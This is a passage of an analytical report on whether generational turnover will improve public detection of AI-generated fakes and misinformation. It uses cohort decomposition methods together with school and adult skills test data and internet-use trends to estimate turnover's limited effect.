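Trust in other people matters for deception, and in the United States it has fallen from one birth cohort to the next. In *Dissecting the Lexis Table*, Fosse (2023) used General Social Survey data from 1972 to 2018 to show that each new cohort was much less trusting than earlier ones had been at the same age. Cohorts also became slightly less trusting as they aged, so the higher trust among older Americans in a single survey does not mean that people become more trusting with age. In his model, which separates out change over the life course, about 38% of people born around 1952 said that others can be trusted, compared with 32% of those born around 1962.

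Comparing people of the same age in different years rules out ageing as the explanation, but it doesn't separate the effect of birth year from the effect of the times. Fosse's result shows that a single survey can mislead badly, because the age gap suggested that people were changing in the opposite direction from how they did.

It also suggests that turnover may pass on wariness. Less trusting cohorts have been replacing more trusting ones, so Americans have become warier of one another without many individuals changing their minds. Wariness may protect some people from fraud, but a general reluctance to trust is closer to response bias than to discernment.

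### Skills may not settle as attitudes do

Kiley and Vaisey analysed items on attitudes, beliefs, self-assessments and social behaviours, not abilities, so their result gives little direct evidence about whether a 25-year-old who can spot a deepfake will still be able to at 65.

Their method also misses some of the changes that matter most for skills. It detects when people's answers change relative to one another, but not when everyone's answers shift in the same direction. If the whole public learned over four years that a video call can be faked, the method would detect no updating.

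In the retest, Vaisey and Kiley found only three items for which the updating model fit better in every group of interviewees: owning a gun, going to a bar and reading a newspaper. Newspaper reading is probably the closest of these to the habits that help people judge information. Kiley and Vaisey had suggested that changes last when something outside the person supports them, as friends do for someone who starts going to a bar. A habit of checking sources could also last if colleagues or family expect it.

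Studies of teaching, such as the one on the online course for Americans over 50, give more direct evidence that skills can change after childhood. Skills can also decline, as eyesight, hearing and memory do. A person may hold the same political opinion for 40 years without effort, but keeping a skill usually takes practice.

Researchers have seldom compared how young and old people judge news at two points decades apart. Watkins describes one such comparison, from Washington State University, in *Generation gap persists when judging news credibility*. In 1994, Erica Austin's team found that younger people tended to judge a story by its content, while older people paid more attention to the reputation of its source. Follow-up research two decades later found the same difference.

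If this habit followed birth year, the young people of 1994 would have kept it into their forties, and the dividing line would have moved up the age scale with them. An age effect would instead produce a similar gap between a new set of young people and a new set of older people. The evidence is thin, because Watkins gives no figures or exact ages for the groups. But if he is right, many of today's young adults will start to pay more attention to sources as they get older, which is closer to what professional fact-checkers do.

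### Whether new cohorts arrive with more skill

Even if people kept their skills for life, turnover would raise the average only if each new cohort arrived with more skill than the one it replaced. Researchers can check this with repeated school tests, which compare people of the same age born in different years.

The International Computer and Information Literacy Study (ICILS) tests how well pupils in their eighth year of school use computers to find, judge and present information. Its three rounds, in 2013, 2018 and 2023, tested children born around 1999, 2004 and 2009. The last group was born after the first iPhone went on sale. If growing up with technology taught people to handle information, that group should have scored higher than the earlier ones.

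Fraillon (2024), in *IEA Insider 2024*, reports no evidence of gains in pupils' scores between 2013 and 2018 in the countries that took part both times. IEA, the research association that runs the study, found no improvement over the full decade either, according to its annual magazine, and IEA (2025) calls the results a strong concern. Pupils' use of technology grew over the same years (IEA, 2024). In the United States, the average score fell from 519 points in 2018 to 482 in 2023, according to *U.S. eighth graders' scores decline*, a summary by IES, the US government's education research agency.

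Pupils' digital skills are also low. IEA's *ICILS 2023 International Report results and resources now available online* reports that almost half of pupils understood at least the basics of using a computer. The European Union's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, in *International Computer and Information Literacy Study*, estimates that 43% of EU pupils lack basic digital skills, compared with 51% in the United States and 27% in South Korea.

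Reading has declined more clearly. The 2025 round of PISA tested 760,000 15-year-olds in 91 countries and economies. The average reading score has fallen from a high of 501 in 2012 to 466, and students now read at the level once expected of those a year younger, according to *Teen reading slumps to worst this century* (Thomas, 2026). OECD's *The State of Global Education, according to PISA* reports that mathematics scores across OECD countries fell by 22 points between 2015 and 2025, and science scores by 7.

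According to OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)*, the share of "hasty" readers, who read quickly but inaccurately, nearly doubled between 2018 and 2025, to 9%. People who skim are less likely to notice when a web page's evidence does not support its headline. Thomas's report links the decline in reading to rising screen time. If that is right, growing up with digital devices may be weakening one of the skills that the turnover forecast assumes it strengthens, though the trend alone cannot establish the cause.

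Some of the decline may be due more to events of the period than to birth year. The pandemic, for example, closed schools in many countries between the 2018 and 2023 rounds of ICILS. Pupils who lost lessons might catch up as adults or might never do so, in which case a period effect would have become a cohort effect. But reading scores peaked in 2012, and ICILS scores were already flat by 2018, so the pandemic cannot explain the whole decline.

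These tests do not measure resistance to AI-generated deception. Teenagers could read less well than their predecessors and still be quicker to suspect a cloned voice. They are also not doing badly at everything. OECD (2026) reports that almost two thirds of students reached the expected level in solving problems with computational tools, though only half did so and also showed basic proficiency in science, reading and mathematics. The OECD will publish its full results on learning in the digital world in May 2027, which may show more clearly what this cohort can do online.

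Tests of adults do not show turnover raising skills either. The OECD's Survey of Adult Skills tests people aged 16 to 65. Between its 2012 and 2023 rounds, average literacy improved significantly only in Finland and Denmark, and stagnated or declined in the other countries. In that time, the 11 oldest birth years left the age range and 11 younger ones entered it. People near retirement had generally scored lower than younger adults in 2012, so if everyone had kept their scores, the average should have risen. Either the older group scored lower partly because of their age, or something else, such as migration or lack of practice, cancelled the gain.

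National surveys of media literacy cannot yet show whether each new group of young adults judges information more accurately than the last. The British regulator Ofcom has repeated its surveys for many years, but they mostly cover what people use, what they say they do and how confident they feel, so they are better at tracking changes in habits than changes in accuracy.

### How older people went online

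The age gap in internet use narrowed much faster than generational turnover alone could explain. Pew Research Center found that 14% of Americans aged 65 and over used the internet in 2000, and 75% did by 2021.

Much of that rise came from turnover in who was 65 or over. Anyone that age in 2021 was at least 44 in 2000, when about 61% of people aged 30 to 49 and about 46% of those aged 50 to 64 were online. If everybody had kept the habits they had in 2000, roughly half of people 65 or over would have been online in 2021. The remaining 25 points or so came from people who started using the internet after 2000, when they were in their mid-forties or older.

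A forecaster in 2000 who treated internet use as fixed for each cohort would therefore have greatly underestimated later internet use among older people. The settled model fails here because changes in their surroundings gave people who were already old reasons to learn. Devices became cheaper and easier to use, relatives moved their photographs and messages online, and banks and government offices encouraged their customers to go online too.

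Going online is much easier than learning to judge what is there, so the comparison does not show that older people's discernment rose as quickly. Going online also makes people new targets for deception. But the comparison weakens the idea that "late arrivals" will remain a distinct and vulnerable group until they die. Inexperience may have been one reason older people shared more fake news in 2016, and many of them have since had ten more years of experience.

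### Firebaugh's decomposition

The sociologist Glenn Firebaugh developed a simple way to calculate how much of a change is due to turnover. Firebaugh, in *Where does social change come from?*, separated turnover from individual change in American attitudes about gender roles between 1972 and 1988. His linear decomposition needs surveys from at least two different years, and splits the change in a population's average into two parts:

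change in average = (b₁ × years passed) + (b₂ × rise in mean birth year)

Here b₁ is the yearly change among people born in the same year, and b₂ is the difference in score between people born one year apart who take the same survey. The second part is the contribution of turnover.

A recent study of American children shows how the method works and how it can mislead. In *Contextualizing Trends in Television Viewing and Computer Use Among U.S. Children*, Kranjac and Kranjac (2026) examined screen time among 5- to 11-year-olds, which rose from 2.95 hours a day in 2001–2002 to 4.26 hours in 2017–2018. Of this 1.31-hour increase, change within cohorts added 3.09 hours, turnover subtracted 1.97, and a residual added 0.19. Dividing the turnover component by the 14-year rise in the children's mean birth year gives a b₂ of about −0.14 hours per birth year. Kranjac and Kranjac conclude that turnover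 partly offset the increase.

By 2018, turnover had replaced all the children of 2001, who had grown out of the age range. In some comparisons, later cohorts also used screens more than earlier ones had at the same age. At ages 7 and 8, children born in 2005–2007 averaged 3.25 hours, compared with 2.74 hours for those born in 1996–1998.

The minus sign probably comes from age, because in any one survey the children born later are younger, and younger children use screens less. Fosse shows that, in general, b₁ = α + π and b₂ = γ − α, in the notation used earlier for age (α), cohort (γ) and period (π) effects. The "turnover" part, b₂, therefore subtracts the age effect from the cohort effect, so it is a fair estimate of what turnover will achieve only if the age effect is zero. Fosse also quotes the sociologist Norval Glenn, who came to doubt that such decompositions were of much help in understanding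 change.

Despite this limitation, treating the entire age gap as a cohort effect gives an upper limit on how much turnover could add to resilience against deception, as long as ageing does not improve the skill in question.

### The most that turnover could add to detection

In the portrait test, accuracy fell by 0.607 percentage points per year of age on phones and by 0.230 points on computers. If each gap is entirely a cohort effect, these figures are also the values of b₂.

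If the average age of adults stays the same, their mean birth year rises by exactly one year every year. Davis (2010), in *A Rough and Ready Approach to Aging and Cohort Replacement*, found that the average age of American adults was nearly constant from 1972 to 2008, when the correlation between survey year and age was only 0.025. Mean birth year rises more slowly in an ageing population. If the average age of adults increases by one year per decade, their mean birth year rises by only nine years per decade.

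With a full year's rise every year, turnover over three years adds:

- on phones: 0.607 × 3 = 1.8 points
- on computers: 0.230 × 3 = 0.7 points

Over roughly the same span, as image generators improved, Americans' recognition of AI-made images fell by about 17 points, according to Epoch AI. At the rates above, turnover would take 28 years to make up that loss on phones and 74 years on computers.

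The comparison is rough because the portrait test and the Epoch AI figures come from different people looking at different images. But the difference is so large that better-matched tests would be unlikely to reverse it. A smaller cohort effect would make the gains from turnover even slower. If ageing accounts for half of the gap on phones, turnover adds only 0.9 points in three years. If ageing accounts for all of it, b₁ is −0.607 and turnover adds nothing, because the decline of everyone who has grown a year older cancels each year's gain from younger entrants.

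The calculation also assumes that scores rise steadily with birth year, but in the portrait results, people in their thirties scored almost as well as people in their twenties, and scores fell steeply after 40. Gains from turnover will therefore slow as the higher-scoring cohorts fill the population. The table below shows how the average score for people aged 20 to 69 would change if each ten-year age group were the same size, everyone kept their score for life, and all newcomers scored the same as people now in their twenties.

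| Years of turnover | Average accuracy | Gain in that decade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78.9% | |
| 10 | 83.4% | 4.5 points |
| 20 | 86.7% | 3.3 points |
| 30 | 88.3% | 1.6 points |
| 40 | 88.5% | 0.2 points |

The most turnover could add is under 10 points, less than the 17-point gap between early and recent image models. Nearly half of that gain would come in the first ten years. Even this estimate assumes that fakes stop improving and that future newcomers are as good as people now in their twenties. Flat and falling school results give little reason to assume that newcomers will do as well.

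American attitudes have stalled in this way before. Davis, in *Changeable Weather in a Cooling Climate Atop the Liberal Plateau*, studied 42 survey items from the early 1970s to the late 1980s. Among cohorts born before about 1946, liberal answers rose by about five percentage points per decade of birth. The trend flattened among people born later, and turnover's contribution to attitude change fell by nearly half over the period. Once new cohorts stop differing from the ones just before them, turnover produces less change each year, even if it continues at the same pace.

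### Headlines would go the other way

The same calculation gives an unwelcome result for news headlines, because older people discerned better. In the pooled American experiments, people about 31 years older scored 0.38 higher on the d′ scale. That is about 0.012 per year of age, so b₂ is −0.012 per birth year.

If this gap is a cohort effect, turnover will lower average discernment by about 0.12 per decade, from 1.19 to about 1.07, as better judges die and worse ones replace them. If it is an age effect, because people accumulate knowledge of the news and of how institutions work, turnover will make no difference. Today's young adults will improve as they get older, and new inexperienced young adults will follow them.

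The second interpretation seems more likely, because older people's lead seems to come partly from knowledge that takes years to gather. In the volunteer sample from 24 countries, the gap was mostly between Generation Z and everybody older, which fits a pattern of people learning a lot in their twenties and then levelling off. But there could also be a cohort effect, given the falling reading scores, since people who reach adulthood reading less carefully may not catch up.

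Turnover does not improve people's judgement of headlines on either reading. If young people's better performance on portraits is a reason to expect turnover to help with deepfakes, then by the same reasoning we should expect it to harm judgements of written news or leave them unchanged.

The evidence leans towards a mix of ageing and cohort effects behind the age gap in detection, because part of the gap probably comes from ageing eyes and ears, and exposure to AI images seems to explain little of it. The case for a cohort effect is strongest for sharing fake news, but older people's growing experience online could narrow that gap without generational turnover.

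### Skills that go out of date

Even when a gap between young and old begins with birth year, turnover may not raise average skill. Suppose every cohort scores 85 at age 25 on detecting the fakes of its day, because it grew up with the technology that makes them. It then loses half a point a year as new kinds of fake replace the ones it learned to recognise. In 2026, 25-year-olds score 85 and 65-year-olds score 65. In 2066, today's 25-year-olds score 65, and the new 25-year-olds score 85. The young always do better than the old, but the average never rises.

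In this example, the gap looks exactly like an age effect in the data because every cohort follows the same downward path, even though its cause, the technology of people's youth, sounds like a cohort effect. Without new entrants the average would fall each year, so continued turnover only keeps it constant.

Some of the evidence on detection is consistent with this. Someone who learned at 20 to identify AI images by their misshapen fingers will have to learn another method by 25. Image models have changed a great deal in three years, while a person who turns 18 in 2026 will probably be an adult for more than 60 years.

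The example assumes that people stop learning after 25, but the history of internet use shows that they don't have to. If adults keep up with new kinds of fakes, each cohort's score will fall more slowly or not at all. The average will then stay up because adults keep learning, rather than because of turnover.

Some habits, such as looking up who runs a website or ringing a relative back on a known number, also go out of date much more slowly than visual clues. A cohort that formed such habits in its teens and twenties might well keep them, as the settled dispositions model predicts, and turnover would then spread them through the population. The school tests provide no evidence that children pick up these habits just by growing up with the devices.
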